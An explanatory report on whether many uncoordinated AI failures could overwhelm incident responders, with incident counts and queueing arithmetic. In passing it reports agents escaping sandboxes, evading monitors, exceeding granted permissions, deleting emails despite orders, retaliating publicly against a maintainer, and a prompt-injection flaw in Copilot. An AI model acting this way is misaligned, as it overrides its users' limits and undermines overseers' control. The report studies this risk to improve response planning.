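# Could many independent AI failures at once overwhelm the people who respond to them?

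## What the threat is and how responders deal with an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm, or nearly does, and someone has to respond. For example, a chatbot might feed a user's delusions, or a coding agent might retaliate against a programmer who rejected its work. The threat considered here is that many AI systems could misbehave in the same period without coordinating, and the people who have to investigate and stop them would run out of time, even though they could have handled any one incident on its own. Most writing about dangerous AI is instead about how much damage one system could do, or whether several might work together against people.

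Response capacity is the amount of incident work that people, tools and institutions can complete in a given time. Saturation occurs when incidents require more work than that, so responders delay some, handle some carelessly and never get to others.

### The argument

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Very many AI systems operate at once.
2. In any period a small share of them misbehave, and one system's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely.
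3. Each incident takes work from people with scarce skills or scarce authority.
4. The supply of that work cannot grow within the period.
5. So if enough incidents arrive in one period, responders leave some of them unanswered.
6. Some of the unanswered incidents do serious harm that a timely response would have prevented.
7. So serious harm can follow although no AI system planned it and no two of them were allies.

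Responders must leave some incidents unanswered when the incidents need more staff hours than are available. Let N be the number of systems, p the chance that any one of them causes an incident in a given month, w the staff hours each incident takes, and C the staff hours available that month. On average, demand exceeds capacity when N × p × w is greater than C. As an invented example, suppose there are a million agents, each has a one in ten thousand chance of causing an incident, and each incident takes 200 staff hours. That makes about 100 incidents and 20,000 hours of work a month, enough to occupy about 125 people full-time.

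Independent failures are unlikely to surge suddenly. The monthly count in this example will stay within about 10 of its average most of the time, and a month with more than 130 incidents will be very rare. A sudden surge is therefore a sign that something connects the failures. Independent failures overload responders gradually, as the number of systems grows faster than the number of responders, until an ordinary month brings more incidents than they can handle. Queues form somewhat before that point because incidents arrive unevenly.

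Some evidence supports the claim that capacity cannot grow at short notice. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a think tank's account of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London, describes response plans that staff have never tested and may no longer remember, and says that building practised teams takes years. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated whether governments could use particular powers and skills quickly enough in various AI crises, and judged that in most cases governments would need to prepare first. These ratings are thin evidence, because the team covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, supplied the ratings itself, and rated each capability at most twice.

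The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that some of the unanswered incidents are serious. Responders triage cases, sorting them by urgency and by how much difference help would make. If they could always recognise the dangerous cases and take them first, saturation would mainly delay minor complaints. So the argument requires either that triage sometimes fails or that the serious incidents alone are more than responders can handle.

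### Three situations that look alike

Suppose that in one week a hospital's scheduling assistant, a bank's trading agent and a software firm's coding agent all do things their owners never asked for. At first, nobody outside these organizations can tell whether or how the incidents are linked.

The three failures may be independent, each with its own fault. Responders then have to investigate each one from scratch, and repairing one system does not fix the other two.

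Or the failures may have a common cause, such as a shared underlying model or software flaw, that makes many systems fail in the same period without coordinating. An essay in Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a possible example. Several organisations had reported possible rogue behaviour by AI systems, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same Israeli startup, which may have accidentally left a testing environment connected to the public internet. A common cause gives responders many cases at once, but each incident takes less work once somebody finds the cause.

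In coordinated action, by contrast, the systems work together, and shutting down one may lead the rest to change their behaviour. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the two cases need different responses. He recommends measures that escalate in stages against an AI system that intentionally undermines human control, because the adversary adapts. For accidents that arise from how systems interact, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. These accidents include cases of "emergent coordination", in which agents compete for resources in a spiral that nobody intended, so coordinated systems are not always hostile.

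Real failures will rarely be entirely independent or entirely due to one shared cause. Many products run on a few models, and two failures with different immediate faults may still stem partly from the same training method. Dung and Mai (2025) make the related point that combining several safety techniques helps only to the extent that they do not all fail together. Responders have to compare incidents to work out whether the failures are connected, which is difficult in a busy week when each investigator is occupied with a single incident.

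### From first notice to policy

The standard account of incident response in computer security, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has four stages: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. Gruetzemacher applies the same sequence to AI incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a software maintainer rejected a code change proposed by an AI coding agent, and the agent then researched the maintainer and attacked them publicly. The agent's operator and underlying model remain unidentified.

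Before anyone can respond to an incident, someone has to notice it. The developer, which trains the model, runs automated classifiers over inputs and outputs, and slower programs that go through the logs afterwards. The deployer, which uses the model in a product, sees effects that the developer doesn't. Users and bystanders also notice incidents, as the maintainer did, including many that the developer and deployer miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults of every sort in live services, so the share for misbehaving models could be quite different.

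Staff at the developer or deployer, or at a security firm they hire, then sort the reports. They throw out false alarms and give the rest a severity level, which determines who sees them next. Gomez and colleagues built a sorting scheme for international use with three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard. The coding agent was classed as an alert, which meant it was worth telling other countries about but not worth a joint response.

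Engineers at the developer and the deployer investigate what the system did and why, along with security firms and sometimes an outside evaluator, an organisation that tests models independently. Investigators need records of what the user asked for, what the agent did and which permissions it had. According to The Future Society, confidentiality clauses typically keep developers and deployers from seeing each other's data, so neither can tell whether a fault lies in the base model, in later training or in the product around it.

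Containment means stopping further harm, and it often has to happen before anyone knows the cause. A deployer can switch off the product or withdraw its permissions. The developer can cut off access to the model, and a cloud company can halt the machines. A government can order any of these if the law allows it. None of these measures helps with the coding agent until somebody learns who runs it, which is why responders can't follow the steps in order in practice.

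The next step is repair, in which the developer retrains or patches the model, the security firm removes whatever the agent left behind, and the deployer restores data and services. Gruetzemacher says responders must remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they would have to contain it again.

Last, regulators and governments decide whether the incident calls for a penalty, a restriction or a new rule. They get involved early because the law sets reporting deadlines. The EU AI Act gives companies 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Engineers who are still looking for the fault will have to spend some of their time on these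 reports.

### Investigative, technical and political capacity

These steps require different people. Investigative capacity is the capacity to find out what happened, and technical capacity is the capacity to contain and repair the damage. Political capacity is how much attention, legal authority and decision-making regulators and governments can give to incidents in a given time.

Mengesha and colleagues distinguish capability, which is what a government must be able to do, from capacity, which is how much of that capability it has. A state with one team that can shut down a runaway agent has the capability, but it may lack the capacity to handle five in one night. A checklist of capabilities would not reveal that shortage. The researchers map capabilities and leave capacity for later work.

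A surplus of one capability cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. If a company's engineers can repair twenty faults a week but its investigators can diagnose only five, it will properly close about five. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. The Future Society describes a similar mismatch between institutions, in which government AI safety institutes have technical expertise but no enforcement powers, while regulators have those powers but lack the expertise to use them well.

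Political capacity depends partly on settling in advance who decides. In February 2026, The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* described China as the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. China classes AI security incidents with natural disasters, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the underlying emergency law, which covers prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction.

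### Where the idea comes from

The closest precursor is Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), which makes three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will do damage in several ways worth considering separately, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms together will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

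Bales makes three assumptions about the future without arguing for them. No single actor dominates the world, change is fast but still slow enough for people to engage with it (using AI tools if necessary), and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit, as the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make paperclips does. He claims only that catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study, not that it is likely.

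Bales supports INTERACTION by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others. He gives four mechanisms: inequality breeds unrest, wealthy elites do not feel the damage and so do not act, disinformation makes agreement harder, and responding exhausts institutions. The last is very nearly saturation. His example is the UK health system, which had little spare capacity at the peaks of Covid. This is good evidence that institutions can run out of capacity. But Covid was a single virus, a very clear common cause, so it is weak evidence about whether enough unrelated failures would ever coincide to do the same. Bales also concedes that the effect could go the other way, since a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, and AI inside government might increase the state's capacity.

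Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a different route in *What failure looks like* (2019). In this scenario, training sometimes produces systems that seek influence and behave well for as long as doing so gains them influence. Society comes to depend on them until it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". A shock such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then causes a few automated systems to fail. Their failure worsens the disruption, which exposes more systems to conditions unlike those they were trained in, and these fail too. The influence-seeking systems do not need to coordinate, because the same change in circumstances gives each of them a reason to stop cooperating with people.

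Saturation requires fewer assumptions than Christiano's scenario, in which one failure helps to bring about the next, or Bales's model, in which whole categories of harm aggravate each other, probably over years. Incidents can saturate responders even if they interact only by competing for the responders' time. A trading agent's failure in Frankfurt does not make a hospital assistant in Leeds more likely to fail, but if both run on one developer's models, both incidents may need the same few engineers. Time spent on the bank's incident then delays work on the hospital's, and patients can suffer even though there is no causal link between the two faults. Saturation does not require any system to seek influence, and the harm can be serious while falling far short of existential. The accounts are compatible, since a long period of saturation would be the kind of vulnerable period in which Christiano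 expects a cascade to begin.

### Incidents, emergencies and crises

Writers on crisis preparedness distinguish incidents from emergencies and crises roughly by who has to act, though usage is loose. The organisations directly involved can handle an incident through their normal procedures. An emergency requires special powers or resources, and The Future Society wants governments to decide in advance when such powers take effect and who then leads. In DRJ's *When an Incident Becomes a Crisis*, a company's crisis begins when the consequences require executive authority and coordination well beyond the original responders.

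The boundaries for AI are unsettled. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, call the lowest level of their scale "deviation". It covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are not severe or persistent enough to rank higher.

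All of these scales grade one event at a time, so they can miss a danger that comes from many events together. California's SB 53 sets its catastrophic threshold at a single incident that kills or badly injures over 50 people, or destroys property worth over $1 billion. Gomez and colleagues point out that a breach that did documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both figures. A hundred such breaches in a month would each fall below them too, even if together they occupied every investigator in the state. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause and judging the severity of the group, as EU rules already require of banks and other financial firms. That should work well for failures with a common cause, but truly independent failures have no shared root cause, so this scheme would probably still assess them one at a time.

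If many independent AI failures overwhelmed responders, officials investigating any one of them would correctly report an isolated failure. Someone would therefore have to declare a crisis based on the workload alone, which is partly a political act. Chatham House, the British policy institute, argues from past cases that framing determines whether people see an incident as an isolated failure or as a larger threat that justifies an exceptional response.

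## How often AI incidents occur and whether they come together

To declare a crisis based on workload alone, officials would need to know the arrival rate, the number of new incidents per unit of time. No public source gives a reliable figure. Several organisations count AI incidents, but their totals range from 44 to about 19,000, mainly because they count different things.

### Misbehaviour in tests

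METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has the smallest total, 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. For the report, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 of the cases came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously.

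METR chose these cases to show what agents do, so they are weak evidence of how often agents do it. It found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and listed only the most interesting. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, which probably reflects Anthropic's openness more than its models' behavior. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

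The numbers are far larger inside the companies. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These included escapes from sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) and attempts to get around monitors. Some happened in real use and others in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Many attempts failed, and most are not known to have harmed anyone.

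Even a low rate can produce such totals, because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts. Other tests give much higher rates. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes an experiment at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs. Multiplying either percentage by the number of agents in use would not give a reliable count of incidents, because both rates depend on how strongly the test encourages the agent to break its limits.

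### Misbehaviour in real use

The most systematic count of agents acting against instructions in ordinary use comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched X for posts in which people shared screenshots or transcripts of AI systems behaving badly. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction.

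Their searches returned about 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap language model discarded nearly 95% of these. A stronger model gave each of the remaining 183,420 posts a score out of 9 for evidence of scheming, and 895 scored 5 or more. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents. They also checked the model's scoring on 52 posts that two people had rated. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.77 between the model and the people's consensus, and 0.70 between the two people.

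Most of the 698 incidents were fairly minor or only partly documented, and 516 got the lowest qualifying score. In a typical case, an agent that was blocked from deleting files found another way to delete them. The only incident to score 8 was the coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer, and none scored 9.

The monthly count rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Over the same months, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general rose by a factor of 1.3. So growing talk about AI does not explain most of the increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest three possible explanations, which their data cannot separate: the models may have become more prone to misbehave, more people may have been using agents, or users may simply have been posting better evidence.

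The centre also runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which relies on posts on X too. It has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye (2026), and software developers posted most of them. The observatory considers this an underestimate, because it can record an incident only if somebody notices it, sees that it matters and writes about it publicly. If an agent wrongly rejects an insurance claim, for example, the claimant may never learn that an agent was involved.

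### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database collects alleged harms and near harms from media reports and public submissions. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that the number of incidents in it rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

The AI Incident Database numbers incidents in the order it adds them, so the numbers show how fast it is growing. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025). The next edition listed 108 for November 2025 to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026), and the numbering implies 109 for February to April. There were 148 from May to July. By mid-November 2026, the highest number on the database's front page was 1828, which means it had added about 210 more in three and a half months, or around 60 a month, up from about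 34 a month a year earlier.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against treating clusters in these entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton became interested in AI-generated election videos there and searched back through the local press. Entries can also appear months after the event. In February, an agent called OpenClaw deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite repeated orders to stop, and the database added the case in the May to July batch. The same event also appears to be among the 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, so adding the counts together would count some incidents twice.

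Few of the database's entries involve an AI system misbehaving on its own. The largest group in that batch was scams and impersonation, with 27 entries. Only 11 concerned agents and cybersecurity, and some of those involved people misusing AI, such as an alleged phishing operation that used Google's Gemini.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to scan the news and classify events, has the largest total. It counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. The total was about 18,935 when the newest entries dated from 10 November 2026, and about 19,051 a few days later. The entries for a single day included Qantas cutting 850 jobs, Microsoft lobbying against a ban on Chinese components, and a forecast of job losses in Germany, none of which would require work from an incident responder.

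Calculating a growth rate from the monitor's totals isn't safe either, because they evidently change for reasons other than new events. In September 2026, an OECD listing whose newest entry was from the 14th showed about 17,629 items, while one with an entry from the 16th showed about 17,048. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention.

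### More incidents or more reports

All of these counts rise when AI systems misbehave more often, but also when people look harder or companies disclose more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a policy of publishing cases of misalignment and came with six reports from the previous six months. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), the company disclosed four more a month later, including two that it rated critical and had failed to discover or disclose for months. A chart of disclosures would show a surge that autumn, though much of the misbehaviour was older.

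There is also no agreed definition of a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether the same failure in many separate deployments of a model is one incident or many. The answer strongly affects whether incidents appear to come together. Shaffer Shane and colleagues merged groups of posts if they concerned the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days and were worded similarly enough. That is sensible when a post goes viral. But if an update made one coding assistant delete files for ten different customers, the same procedure might record a single incident and hide the cluster.

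Agents probably misbehaved more often in early 2026 than in late 2025, if only because more people were using them, but nobody can say by how much. Whether the growth is in incidents or in reports matters less for overload than it might seem, because someone has to read and sort every report that reaches a response team, including reports of behaviour that had gone unnoticed for years.

### How often independent failures would overload responders

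Even without a reliable arrival rate, it is possible to work out how independent failures would be spread over time. If very many systems each have a small chance of failing in a given week, and the failures are independent, then the weekly number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k incidents in a week is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the average number per week, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The formula needs only the average, which it assumes is steady. The typical distance from the average is the square root of λ, so with an average of 10 most weeks bring between 7 and 13 incidents.

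If responders can handle 20 incidents a week, they are overloaded in any week with more than 20. The table shows how often that happens.

| Pattern of incidents | Weeks with more than 20 | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, average 10 | 0.16% | about once in 12 years |
| Independent, average 11 | 0.5% | about once in 4 years |
| Independent, average 18 | 27% | about 14 weeks a year |
| Average 10, tripled in one week out of 20 | 5% | 2 or 3 weeks a year |

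If responders can handle 20 incidents a week, overload is rare when the average is 10 a week but common when it is 18, even though they could still cope with an average week.

In the last row, a common cause such as a faulty software update triples the average to 30 incidents in one week out of 20. More than 20 incidents then arrive in about 96% of those bad weeks and in 0.16% of the others, so overload occurs in about 5% of all weeks (0.05 × 96% + 0.95 × 0.16%). The bad weeks raise the long-run average only from 10 to 11. If all failures were independent and averaged 11 a week, overload would occur in about 0.5% of weeks, so bunching the same number of incidents makes overload about ten times as frequent.

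Independent failures therefore overwhelm responders only if their average rate is close to the responders' capacity, while failures with a common cause can overwhelm them even when the average rate is low. The example somewhat understates the load on responders because it ignores work left unfinished from the week before.

A bigger response team protects against independent failures much better than against common causes. Suppose a small team can handle 20 incidents a week and receives an average of 18, while a national team can handle 200 and receives an average of 180. Independent failures would overload the small team in more than one week in four, but the national team in only about one in 15, because random variation is smaller relative to the average when the numbers are large. If the averages were instead 10 and 100, and a common cause tripled them in one week out of 20, the national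 team would be overloaded in practically all of those weeks and would do no better than the small one.

How soon independent failures alone could become a problem depends on how fast the average grows, and the counts give very different growth rates. At the 50% a year that Booth reports for the AI Incident Database, an average of 10 would reach 18 in about a year and a half. At the pace Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured on X, the same rise would take about six weeks. The faster rate is based on only five months of data from one website, so it would be rash to extrapolate far from it. Still, a response team that plans its staffing from news-based databases could badly underestimate how soon it will need more people.

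In principle, anyone with a clean weekly count of AI incidents could test whether they are independent by comparing the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, with the mean. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, while in the example with the common cause the variance is about 2.7 times the mean. The existing counts are poorly suited to this test because Atherton's interest in Kosovo would look like a common cause in the AI Incident Database, and merging similar posts could remove real clusters from the count on X. Evidence about independence therefore has to come mostly from how AI systems fail and what they share.

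### How independent AI failures are

Language models from different companies often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match only a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

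Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right, which complicates comparisons of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure that corrects for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They too found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When they used models to grade other models' answers, the graders favoured models similar to themselves. If that carries over to monitoring, an AI system that a company uses to watch another may miss mistakes that it would also make.

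These results are evidence against treating systems from different companies as independent, but they concern exam questions and gradings, whereas agents mostly cause trouble by taking actions. The evidence of similar behavior among agents is only anecdotal. Among the cases Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe, Google's Gemini changed a settings file to give itself permission to write to a code repository, and OpenAI's Codex wrote a file to disk after noting that it was in read-only mode. Both got around a restriction on writing. One plausible reason is that developers everywhere reward agents for finishing tasks.

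The experiments show that models tend to fail on the same questions, but this does not by itself make them fail in the same week, which is what would overload responders. Suppose a thousand companies use one model, which oversteps its permissions once in every ten thousand tasks. If the companies' tasks are unrelated, their incidents will still be spread over time roughly as the Poisson distribution predicts. The shared flaw raises the average number of incidents per week but does not make some weeks much busier than others. A surge requires a change that affects many systems at once.

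A change to a shared model can affect every product that uses it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors, which stay the same wherever an agent is used; contextual factors, such as the task and the tools; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. System factors can cause whole classes of incidents. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them excessively. OpenAI later suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause the problem. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after somebody changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation.

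Contextual factors can also be shared. Ezell and colleagues mention a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let testers extract private data by emailing hidden instructions. An attacker who found such a flaw first could have used it against many organisations in one week. Tools that agents use can also carry hidden instructions, and a popular tool might pass them to agents built on several companies' models. Many other contextual factors are local. Yue's OpenClaw agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, and SmarterArticles suggests that it lost the instruction to wait for approval while compressing a much larger real one. Another user with a small inbox would not have had the same failure that day.

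No study yet measures how often agents in real use fail together for a shared reason. In the most dramatic case of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but they coordinated their work on a message board, so the case doesn't show how often independent agents fail together. Most likely, there is a steady flow of largely unrelated incidents, made larger by flaws that models share, with occasional surges when an update or a newly discovered exploit affects many systems at once. The Poisson example suggests that the surges will overload responders before the steady flow does, unless that flow grows much faster than the number of staff.

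Such a surge may still be manageable, because each incident takes less work once somebody finds the common cause. OpenAI ended the GPT-4o episode by withdrawing the update. In the example, a bad week brings 30 incidents on average, 20 of them from the common cause. Responders are overloaded if they investigate all 30 separately. But if they recognise the connection early and each of those 20 then takes a quarter of the usual work, the week requires about as much work as 15 ordinary incidents, which is within their capacity.

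## How a backlog forms

If responders receive 25 incidents in a week and finish 20, they begin the next week with five left over. Queueing theory is the mathematics of such backlogs. Much of it goes back to A. K. Erlang, who in 1917 published a formula for how often callers would find every line at a telephone exchange busy.

Suppose there are 20 response teams. Each team works on one incident at a time and takes a week over it on average, so together they can finish 20 incidents a week, as in the Poisson example. Utilisation, the share of response capacity in use on average, is

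ρ = λ × w / m

where λ is the arrival rate, w is the work per incident (here one team-week) and m is the number of teams. If 18 incidents arrive each week, utilisation is 18 × 1 / 20, or 90%.

### Waiting time and utilisation

Some incidents have to wait even when utilisation is below 100%, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Zukerman (2013), in *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models*, derives the mean wait for a single team:

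W = w × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the average number of unresolved incidents ahead of a new one, and each takes w to resolve. If w is one week, the mean wait is one week at 50% utilisation, nine weeks at 90% and 19 weeks at 95%.

When several teams take incidents from the same queue, an incident waits only if all of them are busy. The Erlang C formula gives the probability of that. Let a = λ × w, the average number of teams that the incoming work keeps busy. Over a long period, the number of unresolved incidents rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. This determines how likely each number is compared with the one before it, and the probabilities have to add up to 1. The probability that a new incident must wait is then

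D = T / (S + T)

where

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(m−1)/(m−1)!

T = (a^m / m!) × 1/(1 − ρ)

S stands for the situations in which at least one team is free, and T for those in which none is. The mean wait, counting incidents that don't wait at all, is

W = D × w / (m − a)

Here m − a is the average number of idle teams. The wait therefore grows because all the teams are busy more often and because they have less spare time to catch up.

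The table gives the results for the 20 teams, first with one shared queue and then with a separate queue for each team.

| Utilisation | Incidents a week | Share that wait (shared queue) | Mean wait, one shared queue | Mean wait, 20 separate queues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.4% | 4 minutes | 1 week |
| 90% | 18 | 55% | 1.9 days | 9 weeks |
| 95% | 19 | 76% | 5.3 days | 19 weeks |

An increase from 18 to 19 incidents a week nearly triples the wait in the shared queue. Cutting one of the 20 teams while incidents stay at 18 a week has much the same effect, and would raise the mean wait from 1.9 days to 5.2. A manager might reasonably think that a team could go, because at 90% utilisation two of the 20 are idle on average.

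*Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem* (Stucke, 2026) found a similarly steep curve using records from Apache, a foundation whose volunteers maintain open-source software. Stucke estimated how long critical issues would take to resolve if Apache reserved part of its capacity for them. With 19.7% of capacity reserved, that capacity would be 90% utilised and a critical issue would take 640 days on average. With 35.5% reserved, utilisation would fall to 50% and the average time to 47 days. The 47-day figure is too low to take literally, since an average issue took about 123 days even in uncongested queues. It is so low because the model treats all the developers as one very fast worker, so the repair itself takes almost no time. The steepness of the curve is more believable because it comes from time spent waiting.

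The formulas assume that incidents arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any team can take any incident, and that every incident stays in the queue until a team deals with it. They also assume case lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are shorter than average and a few are much longer. They describe a queue that has had time to settle, which can happen only if utilisation stays below 100%.

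### Shared and separate queues

At 90% utilisation, incidents wait about two days if the 20 teams share a queue and nine weeks if each team has its own. The teams and workload are the same in both cases, but with separate queues, a team with nothing to do cannot help a team that has ten incidents waiting. On average, about five incidents are waiting in the shared queue, compared with about 162 across the separate ones. To cut the wait to two days with separate queues, each team would have to be busy only about 22% of the time, so handling 18 incidents a week would require more than 80 teams.

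An exercise by Zukerman shows the same effect in hospitals. One hospital receives two intensive-care patients a day and has ten beds. A smaller hospital receives one a day and has five beds. Patients stay two and a half days on average, so utilisation is 50% in both. But the Erlang C formula gives a mean wait for a bed of about 26 minutes in the larger hospital and over three hours in the smaller one.

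AI response capacity is split among developers, deployers, security firms, agencies and countries, so adding up everyone's staff would give a much too optimistic estimate. Complete separation is also an extreme case, and even partial sharing removes most of the nine-week delay. If the 20 teams were split evenly among four countries, and each country received a quarter of the incidents, the mean wait would be about 11 days.

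Sharing works only if the teams can do each other's work. Stucke estimated what share of critical issues five software organisations could handle if each project set aside at most a quarter of its capacity for them, first alone and then by borrowing capacity from projects whose past work suggested relevant expertise. At Qt, which makes tools for building software interfaces, borrowing raised the share from 12.8% to 98.1%. At Apache it rose only from 49.5% to 53.1%, because three-quarters of the projects could find no other project with the right expertise. At MariaDB, a database maker, every project had a potential helper, but the helpers were too busy to make any difference and the share stayed at 14.2%. These are modelled results, and people who have fixed similar faults before may not have permission to fix them elsewhere. Permission could easily be the bigger obstacle in AI incidents,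 since an engineer at one developer normally can't inspect another's model.

A shared queue also spreads delays. If a faulty update causes 40 incidents at one company, everyone else's incidents wait behind them. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* describes a compromise used in the company's cloud services, which run a fixed number of queues, assign each customer to a few of them, and put each new task in the shortest of those few. A surge from one customer then fills only some of the queues, and other customers' tasks mostly go elsewhere. Responders to AI incidents could similarly share most of their teams, so that independent failures wait less, but limit how many teams a single surge can occupy.

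### Overload and recovery

Once incidents arrive faster than responders can finish them, the queue does not settle and the waiting formulas no longer apply. The arithmetic becomes simpler. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, write it as a rule for updating the backlog:

new backlog = old backlog + arrivals − completions

with a minimum of zero.

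Suppose all 20 teams are busy but nothing is waiting, and then 30 incidents a week arrive for four weeks. The teams finish 20 a week, so the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 40 after four weeks, not counting the incidents teams are working on. If teams take incidents in order of arrival, one that arrives at the end of the surge waits about two weeks for a team.

Recovery takes

backlog / (capacity − arrival rate)

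If arrivals fall to 10 a week, the teams can also handle 10 old incidents each week and clear the backlog of 40 in four weeks. If arrivals fall only to 18 a week, the teams can clear just two old incidents each week, and recovery takes 20 weeks. During those 20 weeks, 360 new incidents join the queue, and most of them are delayed by a surge that ended before they happened. If arrivals and case lengths vary randomly, the four-week estimate would typically be off by about one week, while the 20-week estimate could easily be off by three months.

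Two organisations with the same capacity could therefore get through the same surge equally fast but recover at very different speeds, depending on how busy they normally are. Amazon gives the example of a computer system that stops processing for an hour while tasks keep arriving. The system needs twice its normal capacity for another hour to catch up, and by then some of the tasks will be too old for the results to be useful.

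More work per incident has the same effect as more incidents. If each incident took two weeks instead of one, the 20 teams would finish 10 a week, so capacity would halve even though nobody had left. An ordinary week with 18 arrivals would then add eight to the backlog. An increase of just over 11% in the work per incident is enough to raise utilisation from 90% to 100%. Counting staff would not detect this fall in capacity. Etcibasi and colleagues estimate the number of staff and their total output separately, using the dates on which cases open and close. They tested the method on open-source bugs and a logistics company's security tickets, and report 91–96% accuracy. Anyone who recorded the same dates for AI incidents could use them to notice falling capacity early.

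Overload can last for years. Stucke estimates that about 94% of Apache's issues joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people finished it. Issues in those queues took about three times as long to resolve as issues in shrinking queues. When two Apache projects moved from growing queues to shrinking ones, the median time to resolve a critical issue fell from 47 days to 15 in one project and from 277 days to 71 in the other. Because this comparison covers only two projects, something else may explain part of the improvement. Apache's issues are also mostly ordinary software work, much of which can wait indefinitely without harming anyone.

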